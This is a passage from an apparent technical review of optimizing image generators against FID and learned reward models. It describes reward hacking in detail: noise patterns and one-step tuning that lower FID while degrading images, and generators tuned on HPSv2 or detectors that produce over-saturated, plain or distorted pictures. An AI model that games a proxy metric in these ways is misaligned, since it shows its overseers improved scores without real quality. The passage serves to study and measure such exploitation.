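Reinforcement learning also makes some of a generator's outputs more probable and others less, so it could lower FID by changing how often certain background objects appear without changing the share of distorted faces. A network cannot set the probability of 250,000 pictures individually, but that may not be necessary, because FID also fell steeply when the weights matched only which few categories ranked highest for each picture.

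An optimizer has more ways to lower FID if it can alter the images themselves. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) froze an ImageNet generator and learned a single noise pattern to apply to all its output. They optimized the pattern for FID by direct gradient descent, whereas reinforcement learning would have to discover such a pattern by trial and error. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56 although the noise was plainly visible.

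A generator can also reach a low FID by accident, without a matching gain in image quality. A GAN trains its generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. Projected FastGAN's discriminator uses features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared Projected FastGAN with StyleGAN2 at roughly equal FID and similar variety, and found many more distortions in Projected FastGAN's faces. StyleGAN2 scored clearly better on the CLIP distance, in line with an earlier study of human preferences. They suspect that the discriminator steered Projected FastGAN's generator toward the ImageNet-like details that lower FID.

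### Only means and covariances count

Even with a perfect feature extractor, FID would also miss some differences between real and generated images, because the Fréchet distance compares only the means and covariances of their features. For example, the generator described earlier makes only two pictures, but if their single feature has values −1 and +1, it gets a perfect score of 0 against a standard normal distribution.

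*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) includes a test with two features. The reference is a round normal distribution with variance σ² in each direction. The test compares it with an equal mixture of four narrower normal distributions, centred at distance λ from the reference mean, two on each axis. The four centres contribute λ²/2 to the variance in each direction. If each narrower distribution has variance σ² − λ²/2, the total is σ² again, and the Fréchet distance is 0 for any λ up to √2·σ. At that limit the four distributions shrink to points, which corresponds to a generator with only four distinct outputs.

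The two-picture trick stops working when there are many features. The feature vectors of two pictures lie on a line, so they vary in only one direction. k distinct pictures can vary in at most k − 1 directions, so a covariance matrix with variation in all 2,048 directions requires at least 2,049 distinct pictures. If the real variance were 1 in every direction, each direction that the generator failed to cover would add at least 1 to the distance. A generator that produced only two pictures would score at least 2,047, and one that produced a single picture for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories would score at least 1,049.

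Still, 2,049 different pictures would provide very little variety. Each would appear about 24 times in a standard evaluation of 50,000 images. Real features also vary much more in some directions than in others, so fewer pictures could bring the distance close to zero. However, pictures with the required feature vectors may not exist. For example, Inception's ReLU activations replace negative values with zero, so no picture can have negative features. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on evaluating generated medical images, points out that these activations also regularly violate FID's assumption that features are normally distributed.

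Optimizing FID alone is unlikely to produce such a set of prototypes. Training starts from a base model with varied output, and a few distinct pictures score no better than many when both match the real statistics. The risk is greater when training also uses a reward that favours uniform pictures.

### The score depends on how many pictures there are

FID estimated from a finite sample is too high on average. Even if the real and generated features have exactly the same distribution, the average over a sample of generated pictures will differ slightly from the true mean, and because the formula squares this difference, errors in either direction raise the score. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured an FID of 11.65 for one StyleGAN2 face generator with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated pictures, 8.31 with 10,000 of each, and 5.30 with 50,000 of each. Repeated measurements at each size differed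 by only about 0.05. Small samples also hide real differences. In *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024), FID needed more than 2,000 pictures to separate generated from real ImageNet pictures clearly, while two other distances needed fewer.

No correction removes the bias for every distribution at a fixed sample size, according to a proof by Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*. Using the same number of pictures for every generator would solve the problem if the bias were equal for all of them. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that it is not. To a good approximation,

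FID with N pictures = FID with unlimited pictures + K/N

where K depends on the generator. Suppose generator A has a true FID of 5.0 and K = 50,000, and generator B has a true FID of 5.5 and K = 10,000. With 50,000 pictures, A scores 6.0 and B scores 5.7, so the worse generator wins. With 100,000, A leads by 5.5 to 5.6. Chong and Forsyth found such a reversal between two GANs with the same architecture that they had trained separately. Their remedy is to measure FID at several sample sizes and extend the straight line to 1/N = 0.

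At the usual sample size, the bias seems to matter little when generators clearly differ. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, calculated the ordinary and extrapolated distances for 41 generators and got essentially the same rankings. Random variation in training also makes it harder to compare generators with similar scores. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained several hundred SiT networks and found that retraining with a different random seed changed FID 3.2 times as much as generating new images from the same trained network. They advise treating differences below about 1.3% as inconclusive. The subset-replace method's gain on EDM2-S, from 2.57 to 2.52, is 1.9%, which is above that threshold.

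An optimizer whose reward is computed from a small batch can exploit the sample-size bias by making the generator's pictures less varied. Suppose pictures have one normally distributed feature, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real pictures, and the generator's mean is also 0. A batch of one picture with feature value x has mean x and standard deviation 0, so its distance from the real distribution is x² + 1. The generator therefore scores best by always producing a picture with feature value 0. With batches of two, the expected distance is lowest when the generator's standard deviation is 0.56, and with batches of ten, when it is 0.92.

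With 2,048 features, the incentive persists at much larger batch sizes, because 1,024 pictures cannot match a full covariance matrix. This may partly explain why FID got worse when Yang and colleagues optimized it by direct gradient descent on single batches. Large background sets and running averages weaken the incentive.

### Copies of the training pictures

Evaluators usually compute FID against the generator's training images. A generator that reproduced its whole training set would match the means and covariances exactly and get an FID of 0. A random sample of the copies would do slightly worse because of sampling error. Real photographs kept out of the training set also score worse than a full copy. Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 1.68 for ImageNet's validation images. Many recent generators report about 1.5 or less, although people can still tell their output from photographs.

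Stein and colleagues state that Fréchet distances are not designed to detect memorization, so they looked for copies directly. They generated 100,000 pictures with each of the 41 models and measured the pixel distance from every picture to its nearest training picture. They divided each distance by the typical distance between that training picture and its own nearest neighbours. A low ratio suggests a copy, but the threshold needs tuning by hand for each model and dataset.

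On CIFAR10, a dataset of simple, tiny pictures with many duplicates, most of the models reproduced some training pictures almost exactly. On ImageNet and two other large datasets, Stein and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying, but they found looser reproductions of the same subject. These made up less than 0.5% of the pictures from DiT-XL-2, a large diffusion model.

Stein and colleagues recalculated two automatic memorization scores using test images, which the models could not have memorized. The results hardly changed, so these scores must mainly reflect something other than copying.

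Tuning a generator on FID does little to encourage copying, because the reward contains only the means and covariances of the real features and so does not direct the generator toward any particular training picture. But a copy and a new picture with the same feature vector receive the same reward, so a base model that already reproduces some training pictures can produce them more often without penalty. This is most likely when the training set is small.

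### Comparisons with human raters

Stein and colleagues also ran what they believed to be the largest human evaluation of image generators at the time. It covered 41 models, including diffusion models and GANs, across four datasets: CIFAR10, ImageNet, FFHQ and LSUN-Bedroom. At least 25 of the 1,036 participants judged each model. After practising on 40 pictures with feedback, each participant labelled 200 pictures as real or fake. Half were photographs from the training set and half were generated. The *human error rate* is the share of wrong answers. A rate of 50% means that people cannot tell the model's pictures from real ones.

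Diffusion models had the highest human error rates on every dataset except FFHQ, where they were level with GANs, yet GANs often had the lower FID. On the three datasets other than CIFAR10, neither FID nor any other common measure based on Inception correlated strongly with the human error rate. Stein and colleagues call a correlation strong if it is at least 0.5 in size and statistically significant.

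With only 8 to 11 models per dataset, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 or 0.7 to be significant, so the test could miss a moderate one. The study also used each model at the settings with its lowest published FID, which narrows the range of scores and can weaken a correlation. But for the same models, the correlation was strong when the Fréchet distance was calculated with DINOv2 features. This suggests that in ordinary comparisons, FID's use of Inception features does more harm than its restriction to means and covariances.

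FID also covers variety, while the raters judged only realism, but this difference does not explain why GigaGAN, a GAN, had a better FID than many of the diffusion models. When Stein and colleagues measured variety within each ImageNet category using the Vendi score, GigaGAN's images were much less varied than those of most of the diffusion models.

In one comparison where FID and human raters disagreed, FID was the better guide to variety. Raters found DiT's images more realistic with very strong classifier-free guidance than with its usual setting, but the images in each category became much more alike, and FID worsened from 2.80 to 17.24. A developer who relied on the raters alone would have chosen the less varied version.

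Jayasumana and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about FID on modern text-to-image generators. They say Inception represents the varied content of these generators' images poorly. In their tests, according to *M3-Score*, FID sometimes contradicted human ratings, did not reflect gradual improvements, and gave better scores after some distortions.

These disagreements come mostly from the extractor, so an optimizer would exploit them in the ways already described, by changing object frequencies and adding patterns that shift Inception's features. They also weaken the case for FID as a target even without an exploit. If the more realistic of two untuned generators often has the worse FID, a lower FID after tuning is weak evidence that the pictures became more realistic.

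### Why FID has lasted

FID nevertheless catches many of the failures that developers worry about. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues confirmed that adding random noise to generated pictures raises it. It also rises when a generator leaves out some kinds of picture. If half the real pictures have a feature value of −1 and half have +1, their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. A generator that makes only the second kind has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, so the distance is 1 + 1 = 2.

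Although they criticize FID, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call it "highly dependable" for tracking training progress. They add that large FID values reliably indicate failed training, and that improvements in FID from adjusting a model's settings usually come with better images. They base part of this assessment on conversations with people who had trained over 10,000 generative models, rather than on a controlled test.

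Computing FID also requires no human raters. Stein and colleagues paid raters £7.60 an hour, and the median rater took 15 minutes, so using 25 raters per model cost about £50 in wages. That is affordable for a final check but not for every update of a tuning run.

FID lets developers compare a new generator with years of published results if everyone calculates it the same way. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got 5.30 for their face generator with the original TensorFlow version of Inception-v3 and 3.69 with the PyTorch version. Stein and colleagues found that using a different method to shrink the real photographs changed another model's FID by 1.0.

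FID's good record comes mainly from comparing versions of the same kind of generator, trained in similar ways for goals other than FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues warn that FID becomes unreliable when one of two training set-ups is better at reproducing the incidental ImageNet features in the data. Training a generator on FID rewards it for reproducing those features.

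## What optimizing FID does to the pictures

*AdaNAT* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early test of FID as a reinforcement learning reward, left the image generator unchanged and tuned only the settings that control how a masked token-based generator fills in its grid. At each step, the generator proposes a token for every empty position, keeps the proposals it gives the highest probability and empties the rest for the next step. Four settings control each step: the share of positions to empty again, the randomness in choosing tokens, the randomness in choosing which tokens to keep, and the strength of classifier-free guidance. Making a picture in eight steps requires 32 values. Developers had previously set these with simple formulas, such as a guidance scale that rises linearly from step to step.

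Ni and colleagues trained a small network to choose these four settings for the next step, based on the step number and the tokens so far. They used PPO, an older algorithm that clips updates as GRPO does but compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. In the full version, the network chooses settings for each picture separately, based on the half-finished picture.

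With FID as the reward, this per-image version failed, ending with an FID of 55.4. Ni and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of feedback on individual pictures, since one FID value for a whole set doesn't show which pictures' settings helped. They then used the same 32 numbers for every picture and reached an FID of 2.56. A set's FID is a fair score for settings that all its pictures share, as with the eight merging weights in EDM2. The leave-one-out reward and FIDgrad, which give each picture its own score, appeared two years later.

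When Ni and colleagues used FID as the reward for choosing sampling settings, they reached an FID of 2.56. This was slightly better than the 2.68 of AutoNAT, an earlier method that also chose sampling settings to minimize FID, but many of the pictures were distorted or blurred. When they used the pretrained reward model ImageReward instead, the pictures looked better but varied less in pose, scale and orientation. An adversarial reward gave a worse FID of 2.86 but produced what they judged to be the best balance of quality and variety.

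All three versions used a frozen generator, so the differences come from the sampling settings alone. Ni and colleagues judged quality from sample pictures they chose to support their own adversarial reward, with no raters and no held-out measure. The experiment is evidence that FID can rank two versions of a generator in the wrong order. It does not show whether tuning on FID made the pictures worse than before, because they include no pictures from the same generator with hand-set formulas.

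### Gradient descent on a moving population

Yang and colleagues optimized FID much further in April 2026, updating all of the generator's weights. Their method, *FD-loss*, uses gradient descent rather than reinforcement learning. It backpropagates the Fréchet distance through the feature extractor and into the generator.

A batch of about 1,024 pictures is too small for reliable statistics, so FD-loss uses a large population of recently generated pictures to calculate the distance and only the newest batch to calculate the gradient. Before tuning, Yang and colleagues compute the mean and covariance of the real training pictures' features and don't use the real pictures again. They also generate 50,000 pictures with the base model so that the statistics are reliable from the first step.

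They tried two ways to maintain the population. A queue stores the features of the last N pictures, adding the new batch at each step and dropping the oldest one. The alternative stores no individual features, only running averages of the features and of their products:

μ_new = β·μ_old + (1 − β)·μ_batch

M_new = β·M_old + (1 − β)·M_batch

Σ_new = M_new − μ_new μ_newᵀ

M is the average product of each feature vector and its own transpose, which is used to compute the covariance. With β = 0.999, each new batch contributes 0.1% of the average.

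Both versions lowered the FID of pMF-B, the smallest of a family of ImageNet generators that produce a picture in a single network evaluation. After 50 epochs, or about 62,500 steps, FID fell from 3.31 to 0.89 with a queue of 50,000 and to 0.81 with the moving average (β = 0.999).

The one-feature formula shows how this update differs from a reinforcement learning update. If x is the feature value of one picture in a population of N, gradient descent pushes x in the direction

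−N·∂FD/∂x = −2(μ_g − μ_r) − 2(1 − σ_r/σ_g)(x − μ_g)

When the generated mean is too high and the spread is right, FD-loss pushes every picture down by the same amount. It pushes each picture away from the mean, in proportion to its distance from it, when the mean is right and the spread is too small. The expression for this push is also the slope of the FIDgrad reward from the earlier section. Reinforcement learning with FIDgrad makes high-reward pictures more frequent, while FD-loss changes each picture in the direction that raises the same reward fastest.

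Yang and colleagues also divide the loss by its own current value plus 0.01, treating the divisor as a constant. A fall in FID from 0.8 to 0.4 therefore counts for about as much as a fall from 8 to 4, and training pushes the generator almost as hard to reduce the remaining differences in the Inception statistics even when they are tiny.

### FDr, FDr6 and FDr3

Yang and colleagues tuned three families of generators on Inception features, and the largest generator in each family reached an FID of 0.72. Real validation photographs score worse, at 1.68, but people still preferred them in a rater study described in a later section. FD-loss fits the generator to the averages and covariances of the training pictures, and the validation photographs had no such fitting. All three families stopped at 0.72, which suggests that this may be near the lowest value that sampling error allows with 50,000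 pictures.

To compare extractors whose distances have different scales, Yang and colleagues define a ratio, FDr. For one extractor,

FDr = FD(generated pictures, training pictures) / FD(validation pictures, training pictures)

Real validation pictures score 1 by definition. A generator with an FID of 0.72 has an Inception ratio of 0.72/1.68, or 0.43. *FDr6* is the average of the ratios for six extractors:

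- Inception-v3, the network behind FID.
- ConvNeXt-v2, a newer network that also learned to classify ImageNet photographs.
- DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels.
- MAE, which learned to reconstruct hidden patches of a picture.
- SigLIP2 and CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions.

Gao and colleagues introduced *FDr3*, which averages scores from only ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. It is a held-out measure for generators tuned on the other three at once.

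When a generator is tuned on Inception alone, the other five extractors are held out, so FDr6 is close to a held-out measure. For the untuned pMF-B, Inception contributes only 0.33 to an FDr6 of 13.70. SigLIP2 and CLIP, the two extractors that learned from captions, have by far the largest ratios and contribute about two thirds of the total. Like FID, FDr6 compares only means and covariances. Yang and colleagues call it a more robust automatic measure than FID but warn against using it in place of human evaluation.

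### Tuning on one extractor at a time

Yang and colleagues tuned a separate copy of pMF-B on each of five extractors and measured every copy with all six. The table gives FID and the ratios for the other extractors. Lower is better in every column.

| Extractor used for tuning | FID | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.31 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
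| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.64 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |

Tuning on Inception improved every column, and Yang and colleagues judged the resulting pictures better than the base model's. But the optimized score improved much more than the others. FID fell by 76%, while the average ratio across the five held-out extractors fell by about 20%, from 16.0 to 12.9.

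In the bottom three rows, FID instead got worse, more than doubling for SigLIP2, while FDr6 fell much further than it did with Inception. Part of that fall is automatic, since FDr6 includes the extractor used for tuning. The CLIP column doesn't have this problem because nobody tuned on CLIP. Tuning on Inception lowered the CLIP ratio by 10%, and tuning on MAE lowered it by 43%, although MAE, unlike SigLIP2, has no training in common with CLIP. Yang and colleagues also found better object structure in the pictures from the three copies with worse FID. A developer who chose among these six models by FID would have picked the one tuned on Inception and rejected the ones Yang and colleagues thought looked best.

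Scores from Inception and ConvNeXt mostly improve together, and so do scores from the other four extractors. Yang and colleagues describe this as a difference between convolutional networks and transformers. But the two convolutional networks are also the only extractors that learned ImageNet's categories, so the experiment can't separate the effects of design and training. The evidence in the previous section that FID followed incidental ImageNet objects makes training at least as plausible an explanation.

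Tuning can also exploit newer extractors. The Inception Score, which rises with the classifier's confidence, is 232 for real validation photographs. It was 255 for the base model and 399 after tuning on SigLIP2. Such a high score suggests that the pictures became more typical of their categories than real photographs are, and SigLIP2's statistics apparently did not prevent this.

### JiT-B

The results for the other generators look less favourable to FID. The next table compares each base model with the version tuned on Inception for 100 passes (about 125,000 steps). Like pMF, iMF needs only one evaluation per picture, but it works on a compressed version of the picture instead of pixels. JiT is an ordinary multi-step generator.

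| Generator | FID, base | FID, tuned | FDr6, base | FDr6, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-B | 3.31 | 0.77 | 13.70 | 10.66 |
| pMF-L | 2.72 | 0.73 | 9.09 | 6.19 |
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 0.72 | 6.87 | 4.86 |
| iMF-B | 3.45 | 0.79 | 15.29 | 11.34 |
| iMF-L | 1.93 | 0.75 | 9.06 | 6.63 |
| iMF-XL | 1.82 | 0.72 | 8.39 | 6.01 |
| JiT-B | 3.71 | 0.76 | 15.65 | 22.48 |
| JiT-L | 2.59 | 0.73 | 10.73 | 12.75 |
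| JiT-H | 1.97 | 0.72 | 7.66 | 10.18 |

FID and FDr6 both improved for all six pMF and iMF models. For JiT-B, FID fell by 80%, but FDr6 worsened, rising by 44%. FID also fell for JiT-L and JiT-H, while FDr6 rose by 19% and 33%, respectively.

The two sides of the JiT-B row come from different procedures, so the row doesn't show that tuning made the generator worse. The base model used 200 network evaluations per picture (50 steps, with two evaluations per step for accuracy, doubled for guidance), while the tuned model used one. FD-loss trained JiT to produce a finished picture in a single evaluation, which the base model can't do. Yang and colleagues report that the base JiT-L model, when limited to one evaluation per picture, had an FID of 291.59 and an FDr6 of 214.75. Tuning on Inception greatly improved both measures from that starting point. They report no one-step starting point for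 JiT-B, but it must have begun in a similar state.

The JiT-B row is still evidence against using FID to measure quality. The one-step model has a far better FID than the 200-evaluation model but a clearly worse FDr6. Precision and recall, common measures of fidelity and variety, would not have exposed the problem, because the tuned JiT-B scored 0.76 and 0.67, almost exactly the 0.75 and 0.66 of real validation photographs.

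Compared with the 200-evaluation base model, JiT-H improved on two ratios and got worse on three. The ConvNeXt ratio fell from 2.52 to 1.92 and the CLIP ratio from 20.40 to 19.44, while the DINOv2 ratio rose from 4.28 to 5.39, the MAE ratio from 5.65 to 13.21, and the SigLIP2 ratio from 11.91 to 20.70. MAE learned by reconstructing patches of pixels, so its large increase would fit with faulty fine detail, though Yang and colleagues don't test this.

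The generator may have exploited Inception's weaknesses, or Inception's features may carry too little information to teach one-step generation properly. Yang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, saying that Inception alone might not be strong enough for the task. Their shorter runs on JiT-L partly support this. Starting from the same useless one-step model, tuning on MAE alone reached an FDr6 of 9.30 and tuning on SigLIP2 alone reached 9.04, both better than the 200-evaluation base model's 10.73. Tuning on Inception reached 12.86. One evaluation is therefore enough to make pictures that score well on these extractors, and the choice of Inception as the target held the result back.

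JiT also had a learning rate ten times that of pMF and iMF, so its larger updates may have contributed to the difference between the families.

### Fréchet hacking

In August 2026, Gao and colleagues argued that such results include real exploitation. They call it *Fréchet hacking* when the optimized Fréchet distance keeps falling while the pictures, or the distances in other feature spaces, stop improving or get worse. Their evidence comes from the following two experiments, both of which use gradient descent.

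The first is the noise pattern from the previous section, which lowered the FID of a frozen pMF-B by 23%, from 3.31 to 2.56, while visibly damaging its pictures. Because the pattern is the same for every picture, it can't correct a misshapen animal in one picture or add a missing kind of scene to the set. It can only shift and distort the features. Suppose there is only one feature, and its mean over the generated pictures is 0.5 too high. A pattern that lowers every picture's value by 0.5 removes the entire mean term of the distance, even though it adds noise to every picture.

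Random noise raises FID (see the previous section), so the effect depends on finding the right pattern. The experiment shows that FID can be lowered in a harmful way, but not that training a generator will lower it that way. Ordinary FD-loss brought the same pMF-B to a far lower FID of 0.77 and improved its results on every held-out extractor, so it must have lowered FID in other ways that helped at least a little.

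The second experiment removes the main ambiguity in the JiT-B comparison by measuring the same generator at two points during tuning. Gao and colleagues tuned a one-step JiT-B generator on Inception. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. By then, the generator had long since learned to make recognizable pictures, and both measurements used one evaluation per picture. Inadequate teaching might explain a CLIP ratio that stops improving, but a rise means that the updates improved the Inception ratio while reducing quality the generator already had, at least as CLIP measures it.

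The two percentages come from a single model and cover a fifth of the full run and one held-out extractor. Yang and colleagues' runs of different lengths give no sign that divergence always grows with time. Doubling the length of tuning on Inception lowered FID from 0.77 to 0.73 for JiT-L, and FDr6 improved slightly, from 12.86 to 12.75. For pMF-B, FDr6 fell from 10.81 to 10.66. These were separate runs, each with a learning rate that declined toward the end, so they can't rule out a temporary worsening during tuning.

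Gao and colleagues also report that longer FD-loss training on three extractors worsened FID, FDr6 and FDr3 for JiT-B. This is weaker evidence of hacking than it seems, because the proxy itself got much worse. FDr3 rose only from 8.45 to 8.63, while FDr6 rose from 5.53 to 7.70, so the average ratio for the three optimized extractors must have risen from about 2.6 to 6.8. A developer watching the training objective would notice this failure.

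A queue that was too long produced a clearer case. With 500,000 pictures in the queue, Yang and colleagues lowered pMF-B's FID from 3.31 to 1.22, but its FDr6 rose from 13.70 to 17.67 and its CLIP ratio from 23.30 to 33.92. pMF-B makes pictures in one step both before and after tuning, so the scores are directly comparable. If the held-out extractors measure the pictures' quality correctly, the result meets the definition of reward hacking. Yang and colleagues blame outdated features in the queue. Age alone can't be the reason, because those features were on average about 250 steps old, while those in the successful moving average with β = 0.999 were about 1,000 steps old. The way old features leave the population may matter more. A queue keeps each feature at full weight until dropping it, whereas a moving average reduces its weight gradually.

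Yang and colleagues deliberately produced the most extreme example in early experiments, by optimizing pMF-B for Inception-based scores, including FID and the Inception Score, at 100 times the usual learning rate. The generator reached an Inception Score of 660, nearly three times that of real photographs, and an FID of 2.09, down from the base model's 3.31. But its FDr6 was 50.66, and its pictures had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours. They repeatedly saw such models during development, some with an FID as low as 0.9, which led them to measure with several extractors.

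Tuning on FID damages pictures without the loss of variety that per-image rewards cause. Recall rose from 0.52 to 0.67 for pMF-B and from 0.50 to 0.67 for JiT-B, so both generators covered more of the range of real pictures after tuning on FID. In Ni and colleagues' samples, the pictures are distorted after tuning on FID and look alike after tuning on ImageReward. Anyone inspecting a generator tuned on FID should therefore check texture and shape closely in single pictures, because a varied set can still contain many flawed ones.

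### Does reinforcement learning do the same?

The proxy reward is the same under both methods, so any set of pictures that gets a misleadingly low FID after gradient descent would also earn a high reward in reinforcement learning. The methods differ in how easily the optimizer can find such pictures. FD-loss calculates which small change to each pixel would lower FID, while reinforcement learning learns only by comparing pictures that the generator has already produced. A noise pattern that the generator never produces, even faintly, earns no reward. If some pictures happen to contain a trace of it, the update can make it slightly stronger, but the trace's effect on the reward is hard to distinguish from the effects of all the other random differences between pictures.

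Reinforcement learning runs have also been much shorter, which gives exploits less time to emerge. The published runs that used FID as a reward lasted 450 to 1,000 updates for SiT, LlamaGen and AdaNAT, compared with 62,500 to 125,000 steps for FD-loss. The gap is more than sixtyfold, although an update in one method is not equivalent to a step in the other. FD-loss also has no penalty for moving away from the base model, while a developer using reinforcement learning can add a KL penalty.

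These differences make noise patterns less likely under reinforcement learning, but they protect less against exploits that only change how often certain pictures appear. The resampling experiment in the previous section lowered FID this way, with no visible improvement. AdaNAT adjusted only 32 numbers and still reached a low FID with poor pictures. The patch ordering that Erbach and colleagues learned with FIDgrad improved FID far more than it improved their held-out average.

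Li and colleagues' tuning of SiT with subset-replace seems to point the other way. FID fell by 30%, and the DINOv2 distance, which was not part of the reward, fell by 28%. But their run lasted only 450 updates and started from a weak model. Without guidance, SiT's FID was 8.30, about five times that of real photographs. Pictures that poor have flaws that affect many extractors at once, so correcting them lowers both FID and the DINOv2 distance. The tuned model's FID of 5.77 was still more than three times the value for photographs, far from the range below 1 where FD-loss was refining tiny differences in Inception's statistics.

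The SiT result also agrees with most of the gradient-descent results. When Yang and colleagues tuned pMF-B on Inception, the DINOv2 distance fell by 26%, nearly the same as for SiT, but the SigLIP2 distance fell by only 16% and the CLIP distance by 10%. SiT's improvement may likewise be smaller when measured with SigLIP2 or CLIP, but Li and colleagues report Fréchet distances only for Inception and DINOv2. In a longer run, the SigLIP2 and CLIP distances could also start to get worse, as they did for JiT-B.

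## Using a pretrained reward model, and how generators exploit it

A pretrained reward model scores one image at a time, so a developer can use its score directly as the reward in GRPO, without the extra steps that FID requires. Many developers therefore use these models to tune text-to-image generators, but this causes its own kinds of damage.

### What the scores measure

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the reward model in *ImageReward* on human rankings of pictures generated from real users' prompts, with four to nine pictures per prompt. Trained annotators rated every picture for fidelity, harmlessness and match to the prompt, then ranked the pictures for each prompt from best to worst. In two months they covered 8,878 prompts, and their rankings gave 136,892 pairs of a better and a worse picture.

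The model builds on BLIP, a network that links pictures and text, and adds layers that turn the combined features into a single score, f. Its training loss for one pair is

−log σ(f(better picture) − f(worse picture)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts the gap between two pictures' scores into the probability that a person would choose the first picture. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. When the model gives the annotators' choice a low probability, training raises that picture's score relative to the other's. The loss depends only on gaps between pictures for the same prompt, so it sets no maximum score and does not define a perfect picture.

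PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices between pictures. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) describes the web app behind PickScore. Users wrote prompts and chose between two pictures, and the app replaced the rejected picture with a new one. HPSv2's training set contains 798,090 choices over 433,760 pairs, according to *Human Preference Score v2* (2023). The LAION aesthetics predictor, by contrast, ignores the prompt and estimates only how attractive a picture is.

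Vision-language scorers use a language model that accepts pictures as input. Some, such as UnifiedReward, output a numerical score. Others, such as VQAScore, use the probability the model assigns to a particular answer, for example "yes" when asked whether the picture matches the prompt.

Some rewards check specific requirements. The text-recognition (OCR) reward from the first section compares the text in the image with the text requested in the prompt. GenEval, a benchmark that developers also use as a reward, runs an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the detector finds three, the counting reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The detector and the OCR software are also pretrained networks, but neither was trained to judge whether a picture looks good.

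### Agreement with people

On 466 prompts kept out of training, ImageReward agreed with the annotators' choice in 65.1% of pairs, compared with 54.8% for unmodified CLIP and 57.4% for the aesthetics predictor. Random guessing would give 50%. Two annotators agreed only 65.3% of the time, so ImageReward predicted one annotator's choice about as well as another annotator did.

Averages over many pictures are more reliable. Xu and colleagues ranked six text-to-image generators by human choices on 100 prompts, and ImageReward's average scores put them in the same order. FID had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the human ranking. But they measured FID on captions from MS-COCO, a dataset of photographs, and ImageReward's correlation fell to 0.77 on those captions. The researchers also did the human ranking themselves.

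These results come from generators not tuned on ImageReward. During tuning, random errors in a score mostly cancel out over many updates, but systematic errors add up. If a reward model scores vivid colours slightly too high on every prompt, each update makes the generator's colours a little more vivid. The pictures eventually differ so much from the reward model's training data that its measured accuracy no longer applies. When Xu and colleagues tuned a generator on ImageReward by direct gradient descent rather than reinforcement learning, they kept the pretraining loss in the objective to prevent rapid overfitting.

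### Vivid colours and plain scenes

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned Janus-Pro, a token-based text-to-image generator, on different rewards and compared the results. They used versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards they used individually were HPSv2; Grounding DINO, an object detector; and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. Each run was planned for about 3,000 updates.

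With HPSv2 as the reward, the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores rose, while scores for object accuracy and prompt match fell. The pictures had striking colours and vivid backgrounds, but many were over-saturated and their objects were less accurate. The scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 updates.

Grounding DINO and ORM had the opposite effect. Their own scores rose steadily, while HPSv2, the aesthetic score and DeQA (a measure of technical image quality) fell. The scenes became simpler, less varied and less realistic, with the requested object at the centre. A detector probably finds an object more easily against a plain background, and neither reward measures how interesting the scene is. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the rewards.

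In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) saw the same over-saturation when they tuned FLUX.1-dev, an open flow-matching generator, on HPSv2. Janus-Pro and FLUX.1-dev make pictures in very different ways, so the cause is probably HPSv2 rather than either generator. Tuning on UnifiedReward instead made the pictures unnaturally dark while the reward kept rising.

### Distorted objects

Hong and colleagues found structural errors with every reward they tried. The tuned generators drew tennis rackets with impossible shapes, gave people duplicate limbs and merged a human body with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards didn't prevent these errors, they collected 202 pairs of pictures. The two pictures in each pair had the same prompt, but only one had visible artifacts. They counted how often each reward model scored the clean picture higher.

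| Reward model | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Flawed picture scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPSv2 and DeQA did no better than chance at scoring the clean picture above the flawed one, and the aesthetic score was higher for the flawed picture in 58% of pairs. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPSv2 gave the clean picture 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. ORM gave the clean picture 0.60 and the flawed one 1.0, and Grounding DINO gave both 0.9.

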